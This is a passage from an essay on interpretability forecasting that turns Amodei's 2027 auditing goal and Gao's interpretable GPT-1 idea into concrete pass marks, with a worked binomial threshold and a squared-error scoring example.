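Amodei's 2027 goal could be checked with an audit completed by 31 December 2027. Independent auditors with access to a frontier model's internals would examine 200 versions of the model, 100 with one problem each and 100 without. Half of the problems would be planted, and half would be natural ones that the organisers had already confirmed. The goal would be met if the auditors found at least 59 problems, raised no more than five false alarms, and found at least ten more problems than auditors limited to prompting.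 With a smaller gap between the two groups, the success might owe little to interpretability.

The figure of 59 comes from the word "most", which means more than half. A method that finds only half of all problems on average would, by luck, find 51 or more out of 100 about 46% of the time, but 59 or more only about 4% of the time.

A forecast for Gao's interpretable GPT-1 might be that by the end of 2028 a team will release a model that predicts unseen text as well as GPT-1 did and passes two tests. In the first, outsiders would replace all of its neurons' activations with values simulated from written explanations, and its prediction loss would have to rise by no more than 3.5%. By the rough rule used earlier for Goodfire's neurons, a 3.5% rise is equivalent to halving the training compute. In the second, outsiders would pick 20 behaviours at random, and the team's circuits for at least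 15 would have to pass causal scrubbing. The random choice matters because Gao says neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

The author inferred these dates and pass marks, which neither Amodei nor Gao has proposed. A forecaster would also have to state a probability. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave the GPT-1 forecast an 80% chance would score 0.04 if it came true and 0.64 if it didn't.
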